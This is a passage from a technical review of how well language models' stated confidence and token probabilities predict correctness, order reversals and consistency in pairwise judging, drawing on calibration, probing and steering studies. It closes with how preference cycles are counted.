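The "causal evidence" in the title comes from a steering experiment based on Gemma's token probabilities. The researchers built a steering direction from questions on which these probabilities favoured an answer over abstaining, either strongly or weakly. Steering with it moved the abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. The study uses stated confidence only in regressions, which show that it is associated with abstention but not that it causes it.

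Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability. Its ECE was 0.16 to 0.27, and refitting the ratings on a separate 1,000 questions reduced that to between 0.001 and 0.032. (The paper's text gives the low end as 0.005, but its table has 0.001 for GPT-4o.) Refitting left GPT-4o close to Judge 1 in the earlier example, with a very low ECE but an AUROC no better than the 0.546 it had before.

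Gemma rated its confidence in much the same way in both experiments. Its ratings were moderately informative on open-ended trivia (AUROC 0.71) but almost uninformative on these multiple-choice questions (AUROC 0.533), which included plausible wrong options.

### Why an internal state can still mislead

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their own accuracy but fail to use it in their confidence ratings. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three open families, and measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe using activations from before the answer predicted that share with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the rating the model gave when asked only how confident it was.

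Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being correct separately from its stated confidence.

The right angle by itself is weaker evidence than it may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are usually close to perpendicular as well. Nor do perpendicular weights guarantee unrelated predictions. If $w_a$ and $w_c$ are the weights for accuracy and confidence, and the activations $x$ have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

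$$\text{Cov}(w_a \cdot x,\; w_c \cdot x) = w_a^{\top} \Sigma\, w_c$$

This can be far from zero even when $w_a \cdot w_c = 0$. Suppose one probe uses only the first number in the activations and the other uses only the second. Their weights are perpendicular, but if the two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so do the predictions. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76.0 to 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79.1 for random sets.

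Their steering results are easier to interpret. Steering the activations along a confidence direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average rating on mathematics problems from 18.2% to 85.8%. They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the rating towards it. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 35.1 percentage points to 3.3, and Qwen's from 36.0 to 10.7. The activations therefore hold useful information that the ordinary rating lacks, but extracting it took a probe trained on marked answers, which someone who has only the model's text can't use.

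Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that push ratings up. They used two models with 3 billion parameters, which answered a question and then, in a second step, rated the answer from 0 to 99. As a measure of the pull towards high ratings, the researchers took the average score that the output layer gives to a set of high numbers and subtracted the average for a set of low ones:

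$$L = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c \in H} z_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|L_0|}\sum_{c \in L_0} z_c$$

Here $H$ is {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99}, $L_0$ is {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}, and $z_c$ is the score of the first token of the number $c$, before the model converts scores to probabilities.

For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the model's answer in the transcript with the right one and measured $L$ again. In the cases where this lowered $L$ sharply, they traced the difference to 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total in either model. Cutting those connections reduced $L$ by 74% to 79%.

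Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which the model rates its own wrong answer high and the correct answer lower. They treat these as the cleanest examples of inflation, but the model could also have learned something false on these questions. In that case, the connections might carry confidence in general rather than inflation in particular. The interventions also greatly improved calibration on whole datasets, but almost anything that lowers the ratings of a very overconfident model will improve its calibration.

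One pair of their results suggests that the strongest correction gives better calibration than a moderate one but separates right answers from wrong ones less well. On a set of factual questions called PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B began with an ECE of 0.570 and a Brier score of 0.495. Replacing the activations of ten key components with averages reduced these to 0.018 and 0.161. Moderate steering left the ECE higher, at 0.063, but produced a better Brier score, 0.146. The intervention affects only the rating step, so the answers are the same in both cases. By the decomposition of the Brier score given earlier, the averaged version must therefore have lower resolution than the steered one (apart from small effects of binning). For the weakest-link rule, that loss matters more than the gain in calibration.

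The studies seem to reach different conclusions about how much a model's rating reflects its accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues call the rating "sophisticated self-evaluation", while Miao and Ungar describe ratings as largely detached from accuracy. Part of the difference comes from the set-ups. Gemma rated answers it had already given, so it could draw on the state at the line break. Miao and Ungar's models gave their ratings before answering, or without answering at all, so they had no such state to draw on. Gemma is also larger, with 27 billion parameters compared with 7 to 8 billion for Miao and Ungar's models.

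The studies disagree about how much information about accuracy the models hold internally but omit from their ratings. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, a probe predicted correctness from Gemma's activations just before the answer, with an AUROC of only 0.59. Even allowing for the different measures, that is much weaker than Miao and Ungar's correlation of 0.80. The most reasonable reading of all four studies is that the rating comes from a real internal state, which tracks accuracy weakly or moderately depending on the questions, and that small models convert this state into numbers that are much too high. All four used questions with known answers, so applying their findings to pairwise preferences is an extrapolation.

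### Ratings near the ceiling

The most visible defect of small models' ratings is that they bunch at the top of the scale, and a lack of internal information doesn't explain this. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B gave the highest possible rating to 97.7% of its answers on 1,000 trivia questions, although only 57.2% of the answers were right. On the same questions, a probe on the model's middle layer, at the last token of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the ratings.

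In the training experiment described earlier, Cacioli tried to get that information into the rating. The target for each question was 5% if none of the model's ten sampled answers was right, rising in steps to 95% if all ten were. This target is close to repeat agreement, but it depends on whether the answers are right, so computing it requires an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a repeat agreement of 1 but a target of 5%.

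The targets clustered at the two extremes. Of the 2,000 training questions, Gemma got 963 right in all ten samples and 729 wrong in all ten, with only 308 in between. The pre-registered filter, which was meant to avoid training on false statements, removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. After Gemma was trained on the rest, its ceiling rate rose slightly, to 98.4%. Under the decision rule Cacioli had fixed in advance, the project should have stopped there.

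Cacioli then removed the filter, which produced the improvement in AUROC described earlier. Because he made the change after seeing the failure, he labels the result exploratory. As a control, he trained another copy of the model on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on correct targets, not only on practice at writing answers and percentages in the right format.

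The retrained model rated 494 of the 1,000 test questions at 5% and 498 at 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. These ratings are far more informative than the original ones, but two answers chosen at random still have the same rating about half the time ($0.494^2 + 0.498^2 \approx 0.49$), and the weakest-link rule can't choose between answers tied for lowest. After the retraining, AUROC also fell by 0.233 on questions of middling difficulty, which the model got right in four to seven samples out of ten, though few questions fall in that range. If contradictory preferences come mostly from close comparisons, a judge's ratings need to be informative in this range.

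Some of the benefit carried over to MMLU's exam questions, which were not in the training data. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a suspiciously large gain from training on trivia. The retrained model formatted its answers differently, so Cacioli had to use different parsing rules to read them. He says the accuracy result needs replication.

### Rewording the question and changing the answer

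If a rating measures confidence in an answer, it should stay the same under harmless changes of wording and change when the answer is different. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested for both properties in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, using ten methods of estimating confidence, 11 models and four sets of factual questions.

To test the effect of wording, they asked each question with ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Whenever the answers meant the same thing, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence ratings. The robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA. These scores are nearly perfect, but a model that always writes "95" would score exactly 1. The test also varied only the instruction for answering,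 and not the confidence question or its scale, which seem the parts of the prompt most likely to affect the number.

Other experiments suggest that the way a model is asked for its confidence can change the rating a lot. To build their steering directions, Miao and Ungar attached notes to the request that encouraged anything from very low to very high confidence. They needed questions that a model would rate below 25% with some notes and above 75% with others, and they found enough. The notes were meant to push the rating, unlike a neutral paraphrase, so this shows how far a rating can move, not how far it usually does. Their paper also gives two different average ratings for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU without steering, 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in another. The experiments weren't designed to be compared, but some detail of the set-up made a difference of about 30 points.

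The wording of the prompt also matters when the model never writes its confidence down. In one part of the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to judge their confidence silently and abstain if it was below a threshold. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

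A prompt wording that shifts every rating equally does not affect the weakest-link rule, because it keeps the ratings in the same order, as recalibration with an increasing map does. The order changes only when the wording affects some comparisons more than others, which can easily happen if the prompts differ between comparisons or if ratings reach the top of the scale. Using the same wording for every pair removes the first problem.

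A more worrying result is that stated confidence barely changes when the answer does. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much further apart the ratings were between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest group. A score of 0 means that the rating doesn't depend on the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. A perfect score isn't always appropriate, because two different wrong answers deserve equally low ratings. But on the same questions, a method that asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the token probability of "True" scored much higher, at 0.18 and 0.25. That probability evidently contains information about the answer that the written percentage loses.

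As the earlier example of easy and hard questions showed, ratings can have a high AUROC just by following difficulty. Xia and colleagues take this to its limit with a simulation in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the confidence rating is simply that chance. Its ECE is practically zero and its AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC follows from a short calculation. If $c$ is the rating, right answers have density $2c$ and wrong ones $2(1-c)$, so the share of wrong answers rated below $c$ is $2c - c^2$, and

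$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2c\,(2c - c^2)\,dc = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

In a pairwise comparison, a confidence rating that depends only on the question would be the same whether the model chose A or B. It could still help somewhat in resolving a cycle, because it could be low for close pairs and high for clear ones, but it wouldn't be lower when the model had picked the wrong item from an easy pair.

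### Asking the same question again

The randomness that makes a model's answers vary from run to run can also make it rate the same answer differently. Few studies measure this directly. The closest measure is a stability score from Xia and colleagues, which works like their robustness score but compares sampled answers to one prompt. When the sampled answers meant the same thing, stated confidence scored 1.00 on SciQ and 0.98 on PopQA, so the ratings hardly varied. Here too, ratings clustered near the maximum would produce a high score even if the model assessed itself poorly.

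Published figures can hide this noise. Miao and Ungar generated 50 ratings for each question in their final calibration test and used the average. A user who asks once gets only one rating, which may be far from that average.

Suppose that a model's ratings of two verdicts average 75 and 80 over many runs, and that single ratings of each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the variation is roughly normal and independent, the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2}$, or about 14 points. The verdict with the higher average then gets the lower rating about 36% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each cuts this to about 13%. With averages 20 points apart, even single ratings come out in the wrong order only about 8% of the time. Repetition therefore helps when ratings are close and variable, but it does not reduce an error that recurs on every run.

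### Whether the request changes the verdict

Adding "and say how sure you are" to a prompt may change the model's verdict, because the model processes the request before giving the verdict, even if the rating itself comes last. A request sent in a second message, after the verdict, can't change it, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues collected their ratings this way.

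There is little evidence on how much difference this makes, and it comes from factual questions rather than pairwise judgements. The most useful figure is a by-product of Kumaran and colleagues' abstention study, which compared GPT-4o's answers to the plain questions with its preferences when the prompt told it to rate its confidence silently and abstain below a threshold. Its original answer was still the most probable of the four real options in 81.6% of trials, so another option had become more probable in almost a fifth of them. The figure was nearly the same, 82.0%, when the prompt offered the abstain option but did not mention a confidence rating.

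Asking for a rating may therefore have had little effect beyond that of letting the model decline to answer. Both prompts also differed from the original in other ways, and without a neutral rewording for comparison, it is unclear how many answers would have changed anyway. In the version without thresholds, DeepSeek's original answer remained its top answer on 91.7% of the questions it went on to answer, but on only 67.4% of those it declined. If pairwise verdicts behave similarly, extra instructions will mostly affect the close ones.

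Asking for the rating first also risks influencing the answer, because the model produces the answer from text that includes the rating. The model also has to rate its confidence without seeing its answer. Miao and Ungar compared a prompt that asked only for a rating with one that asked for a rating and then a worked solution. For each prompt, they calculated one direction in the model's activations that separates high ratings from low ones and another that separates high accuracy from low. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt. With the combined prompt, it went as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for high ratings was partly opposite to the direction for high accuracy.

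Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with the rating. Their measurements don't quite fit that explanation, because they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks must have been enough to cause the effect. They also report that steering the rating up or down in the combined prompt made the solutions less accurate. The rating may influence the answer, or steering may reduce accuracy directly by altering the activations the model uses to solve the problem.

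Training a model to give ratings can also change its answers. Gemma 3 4B lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on trivia in Cacioli's pre-registered run and 7.5 in the later one. Only the later run included the 893 questions that trained the model to give a wrong answer, so the cause is more likely to be something the two runs shared, such as the fine-tuning itself.

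## What confidence in a preference means, and whether it predicts consistency

When a model prefers one film to another with 80% confidence, there is no known answer to check the preference against, and it isn't obvious what the 80% refers to. How useful the rating is for resolving a contradiction depends on what it means.

### Three meanings of 80%

"I am 80% confident that A is better" has at least three possible meanings:

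- There is an 80% chance that A is better by some stated standard, such as having fewer factual errors.
- If someone asked again, the model would choose A 80% of the time.
- A is better by a fair margin, at 80 on a scale of strength where 50 means equal.

A small model of a judge shows how these come apart. Let $m$ be the judge's best estimate of how much better A is than B. Let $u$ be the standard deviation of its uncertainty about the true difference, and $s$ the standard deviation of its estimate from one run to the next. If both are normally distributed, and the judge picks A whenever its estimate is above zero, then

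$$P(\text{A is better}) = \Phi(m/u), \qquad P(\text{judge picks A}) = \Phi(m/s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The third meaning is $m$ itself.

Suppose two rooms in the same hotel are identical except that room A costs a dollar less. On a ten-point scale, $m$ might be 0.1, with $u$ and $s$ both 0.02. The first two probabilities are then $\Phi(5)$, practically 1, although the difference between the rooms hardly matters.

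Now suppose hotel C has one glowing review and hotel D has one terrible one. The estimated difference is large, say $m = 4$, but two reviews are poor evidence, so $u$ might be 5. The chance that C is better is $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%. The judge reads the same two reviews every time, so its estimate may vary little between runs. With $s = 1$, it picks C in more than 99.9% of runs.

If both comparisons were part of one cycle, the weakest-link rule would discard the hotel verdict under the first meaning of confidence and the price verdict under the third. Under the second meaning, the two verdicts would be practically tied.

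Confidence means different things in different prompts. *From Weights to Words* asks for "clear" or "marginal", which describes the size of the difference between the options. Other prompts ask for the probability that the choice is right. A model may not distinguish between the two. Token probability measures how often the model would give the same verdict. If the verdict is the first token and the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, a token with probability 0.8 appears in 80% of runs.

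When there is no standard, only the second and third meanings are left. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' film preferences, therefore checks whether those preferences are stable. One criterion is that, averaged over comparisons, at least 95% of a model's answers to a repeated comparison match its majority answer. The study also tries four wordings of the question and predicts that the fourth, which asks about fit with an audience, will produce a different ranking. A change of verdict after that kind of rewording is not a contradiction, because the question has changed.

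The second and third meanings tend to move together, since $\Phi(m/s)$ rises with $m$. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and their "slightly better" verdicts were less consistent than their "much better" ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that model judges' inconsistency also depends on the gap between the two items, and that the pairs behind most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking. That is less reassuring when something important, such as the last place in a shelter, depends on a close pair.

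### Token probability and order reversal

The relevance study by Yu and colleagues shows that confidence, measured as token probability rather than stated by the model, can be a very poor predictor of whether a model will change its choice when two passages swap places. The search queries came from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning Tracks, in which human assessors had graded passages for relevance from 0 to 3. For each query, the researchers sorted the passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and sampled 20 pairs from each combination of two groups. Four small open models judged every pair in both orders and had to choose a winner.

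| Queries | Model | Right in both orders | Reversed | Wrong in both orders | Token probability when right | Token probability when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gemma 3 4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| 2019 | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| 2019 | Mistral 7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| 2019 | Qwen 3 8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 0.974 | 0.946 |
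| 2020 | Gemma 3 4B | 53.8% | 39.9% | 6.3% | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| 2020 | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 23.8% | 10.2% | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| 2020 | Mistral 7B | 61.4% | 30.4% | 8.2% | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 2020 | Qwen 3 8B | 54.4% | 41.5% | 4.0% | 0.982 | 0.962 |

(The three outcomes should add up to 100%, but Llama's figures for 2020 add up to 94%. Its reversal rate of 23.8% may be a misprint for 29.8%.)

When a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. The main problem was that verdicts often reversed when the order was swapped. This happened on nearly a third of even the easiest pairs, which compared a best passage with an unacceptable one.

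The last two columns cover only pairs without a reversal. Yu and colleagues conclude from them that confidence is virtually the same whether the model is right or wrong, and so isn't a useful signal of reliability. That seems fair for Llama. But on the 2019 queries, Qwen's confidence fell short of certainty by an average of 0.054 when it was wrong, about twice the 0.026 when it was right. When nearly all the probabilities are close to 1, they can still be useful for ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, even if the averages differ only slightly. The study reports no AUROC, so we can't tell from it how well token probability separates right verdicts from wrong ones on these pairs.

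As mentioned earlier, token probabilities were above 0.95 in both orders on about 75% of reversed pairs, a result that is harder to dismiss. A model that rated two passages as equally relevant and had no preference for either position would give each a probability near 0.5, so Yu and colleagues' interpretation of a reversal as a sign of equal relevance does not by itself explain the result.

A position effect fits better. Write the preference as log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to the passage shown first. Let $d$ be the pull of passage A's content relative to B's, and $b$ the pull of the first position. The log-odds for the first passage are $b + d$ when A comes first and $b - d$ when B does. If the model picks the first passage both times with a probability above 0.95, both sums are above $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, and so is their average,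 $b$. On that pair, position alone would give the model more than 95% confidence between two identical passages. (The same holds for the second position, with the signs changed.)

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows that reversal rates alone can sometimes reveal position bias. If a judge picks A with probability $r$ in either order, and its errors are independent, the chance of a reversal is $2r(1-r)$, which can't exceed 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first position with probability $q$, the chance is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which can't be below 50%. A Gemma judge in that study reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.88. The rates in Yu and colleagues' study are all below 50%, so they fit either explanation, and the evidence for position bias there comes from the token probabilities.

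Position effects can also make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) calculates the size of this error for a judge whose true sensitivity and position effect are both 1. A statistical model that leaves out position estimates the judge's sensitivity at 0.528, while one that includes position recovers the correct value.

### Stated ratings and order reversal

The closest counterpart for stated confidence is the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, in which fourteen models wrote down a probability for each verdict. GPT-6 Astra did not state a confidence of 0.9 or more in the original order for any verdict it reversed. The open model Qwen3.5 27B did so for 131 of its 187 reversals (70%).

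That comparison makes Qwen3.5's ratings look worthless, but it leaves out how often each model is confident. Qwen3.5 stated at least 0.9 on about 90% of all pairs, so most of its reversals would fall there even if its ratings were random. Combining the counts of reversals with the counts of confident verdicts gives a better picture:

| Judge | Verdicts at 0.9 or above | Share of them reversed | Share reversed below 0.9 |
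|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,605 | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,190 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,701 | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 609 | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,362 | 6% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,671 | 6% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1,658 | 8% | 29% |

For every judge in the table, a confident verdict was much less likely to reverse than an unconfident one. Part of this gap may arise because the counts pool two benchmarks, and JudgeBench is harder than the other. Pooling can't fully explain the gap for Qwen3.5, which reversed 29% of its unconfident verdicts but only 17.7% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. If its confidence had depended only on the benchmark, its unconfident verdicts would have reversed at most 17.7% of the time. Its confidence may still depend on how difficult the pairs are within each benchmark.

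A high rating is therefore evidence that a judge will keep its verdict when the order of the options is reversed, though for some judges it is far from a guarantee. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities helps those judges most. If a model gives A 0.97 in one order and B 0.97 in the other, each option averages 0.5, and the false confidence disappears. Averaging raised the AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones from 0.692 to 0.833 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.817 to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6, which did not reverse its verdicts when it was confident, stayed at about 0.895.

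Results for small models are less encouraging. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict reversals from a single order, using 534 JudgeBench pairs and four open judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The judges reversed on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs. Their original verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of pairs that reversed, so a reversal indicated that the original verdict was less reliable.

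Shaik and colleagues built a predictor from the gap between the output layer's scores for the two verdicts, which is another form of token probability. Its AUROC for predicting reversals ranged from 0.518 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.743 for Qwen3 8B. Adding stated confidence, the lengths of the two responses and the judge's choice raised the AUROC by at most 0.033, and lowered it slightly for Llama. Stated confidence must therefore have added little to token probability, though Shaik and colleagues don't report how well it predicts reversals alone. Their prompt asked for the confidence before the verdict, which they say may have weakened it as a predictor.

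A probe on the judges' activations just before the verdict did better, with AUROCs of 0.621 to 0.850. It also worked on a second benchmark without refitting. As in the studies of factual questions, the models' activations contain information about their reliability that is missing from the rating.

### Repetition and rewording

Asking a model the same question again in the same words usually gives the same verdict. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, and none of the four judges changed a verdict. When they swapped the order, each judge changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. The identical repeats are unsurprising because the researchers set the judges to choose the most probable token every time. Repeat agreement is always near 1 under that setting, so it doesn't show how close a comparison is.

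Li and colleagues gave each of their fourteen judges 48 examples two more times. A third of the examples were factual questions, and the rest were pairs. No judge changed its answer more than eight times in 96 attempts. Qwen3 32B never changed its answer when an example was repeated, but it reversed its choice on about 35% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the two answers changed.

Some judges vary more than others from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this with a flip rate, which is the share of repeated runs that differ from the most common verdict, counting a tie as a separate verdict.

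How wording affects a model's confidence rating is known, but there is little evidence on whether that rating predicts if the model's answers will stay the same when the prompt is reworded. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the judging instructions for the same 48 examples, each of the fourteen judges changed between zero and four answers. That is too few to show whether low confidence predicts the changes, and the study doesn't break them down by confidence rating.

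### When repeated answers are right

Many systems treat a model's agreement with itself across repeated samples as a sign that its answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tests that assumption on questions with known answers. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course each ran some of 394 questions through versions of GPT-4.1, sampling 50 answers per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

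Agreement predicted whether the majority answer was right, but weakly. The rank correlation was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. On GPQA, the largest model agreed with itself most and gained nothing in accuracy from it:

| Model on GPQA | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Results with agreement of 0.8 or more | Share of those wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
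| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The middle two rows come from different groups of runners, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the benefit of reasoning. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old. Ding ran a smaller check on newer Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 and was right on 58% of questions, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%. For Sonnet, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, much higher than for any GPT-4.1 model, so agreement can be a good signal of correctness for some models.

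Many of the confident errors were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every runner who tried the question got high agreement on wrong answers, even though they wrote their own prompts. Models from different companies shared some of these mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten. Ding estimates that about 31% of such answers would match by chance, given how often each model picks each letter. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would produce the same pattern.

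The order of the options also affects which answer a model gives. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and sampled 50 answers to the original and to each shuffled version. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three versions for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Sampling 50 answers in one fixed order would not reveal this, just as repeating a pairwise comparison in the same order doesn't reveal that the preference reverses when the items are swapped.

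The better results on AIME suggest that agreement between runs is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model is right in 30% of runs. If its wrong answers are scattered over hundreds of numbers, the right answer may still be the most common. If there is only one possible wrong answer, the other 70% of runs will agree on it. A pairwise comparison without ties has only one wrong answer, so agreement is probably less trustworthy there than on AIME.

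Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, propose a harder test than repetition. They put a sentence on the same topic before the question, chosen so that it has no bearing on the answer. Before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, comes a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle. They sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 to altered versions, and compare the two distributions:

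$$\text{C3} = 1 - \tilde{D}\left(P(Y \mid x),\; P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\right)$$

Here $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to the original question $x$, $P^{\mathcal{E}}$ is the distribution over the altered versions, and $\tilde{D}$ is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency. A score of 1 means the added sentences did not change the distribution of answers.

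These are the AUROCs for telling right outputs from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models:

| Benchmark | Task | C3 | Repeat agreement | Agreement across paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU statistics | Multiple choice | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
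| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| FActScore | Long factual answers | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval | Computer code | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |

C3 has the highest AUROC on every benchmark, but it beats plain repetition by only 0.015 to 0.079. All three consistency measures do much worse on multiple choice than on open answers, which fits the pattern in Ding's study. Pairwise verdicts are closer to multiple choice, so the SVAMP figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

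Stated confidence is close to useless in this table. It did better in most of the studies of recent models described earlier, and the table's average over 16 models can hide a few whose stated confidence is useful. In his own comparison, on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, Ding found a smaller difference between repeat agreement and stated confidence. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for repeat agreement and 0.21 for the average of ten stated ratings. The margins of error were wide, and the software could read ratings for only 39 of the questions.

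### Whether stated amounts fit together

If a rating measures how much better A is than B, ratings for different pairs should add up like distances along one scale. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) test this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, using dollar amounts because they are easier to compare than percentages. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. For the first, the models estimated the most the person would pay for an item. For the second, they saw two items with listed prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

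If the answers come from a single utility function, an item $x$ listed at price $p$ is worth $U(x) - p$ to the person. Suppose a model states that someone would pay at most \$300 for hotel X and \$240 for hotel Y, and the listed prices are \$200 and \$180. The person gains \$100 from X and \$60 from Y, so Y would have to be \$40 cheaper for the two to be equally good. If the model answers \$10 when asked directly how much cheaper Y would have to be, the two answers differ by \$30.

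A second check stays within one type of question. The amount separating X from Z should equal the amount separating X from Y plus the amount separating Y from Z. Ford and colleagues also ran an overall test, which finds the utility function that fits all the average answers best and measures the error that remains:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{c=1}^{Q}\left(\bar{Y}_c - m_c(\hat{U})\right)^2}$$

$Q$ is the number of questions, $\bar{Y}_c$ is the average answer to question $c$ over repeated runs, and $m_c(\hat{U})$ is the answer that the best-fitting utility function implies. More runs reduce the random part of the error but can't remove a lasting disagreement between answers.

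Ford and colleagues found large, persistent disagreements, especially between the two types of question, and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. However, their test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever they buy. A traveller with a strict limit of \$200 might pay at most \$200 for either of two good hotels and still want a \$50 discount before accepting the worse one. Answers that describe this traveller correctly would fail the test.

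This is a reason to doubt that stated ratings measure how strong a preference is, although Ford and colleagues did not study confidence percentages. The weakest-link rule compares ratings from only one type of question, so it avoids comparisons between formats, where the disagreement was worst. It also uses only the order of the ratings, so they could be useful even if the distances between them are inconsistent.

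Anyone who treats the percentages as amounts can apply the second check to them. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 90% (9 to 1) and B beats C at 80% (4 to 1), then A should beat C at 36 to 1, or about 97%. A judge that reports 70% for A over C is inconsistent about amounts, even though its three verdicts form a valid ranking. A preference cycle always fails the check, because the three log-odds around it should sum to zero but are all positive.

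## How often preference cycles occur, and whether they are mistakes

Published rates of preference cycles range from about 4% to 23%, but much of this variation comes from how researchers count cycles and which items they compare.

### Counting cycles

Pokharel and colleagues use a count that Kendall and Smith devised to check the reliability of human judges. It applies when a judge has compared every pair in a list and there are no ties. If the verdicts on three items fit a ranking, exactly one of the three beats both of the others. An item with $s_i$ wins therefore comes top in $\binom{s_i}{2}$ triples, one for each pair of items it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triples among $n$ items leaves the circular ones:

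$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{s_i}{2}$$

The coefficient of consistency, $\zeta$, compares this count with the largest number of circular triples that $n$ items allow:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-1)/24 & n \text{ odd} \\ n(n^2-4)/24 & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means no cycles, and 0 means as many as possible.

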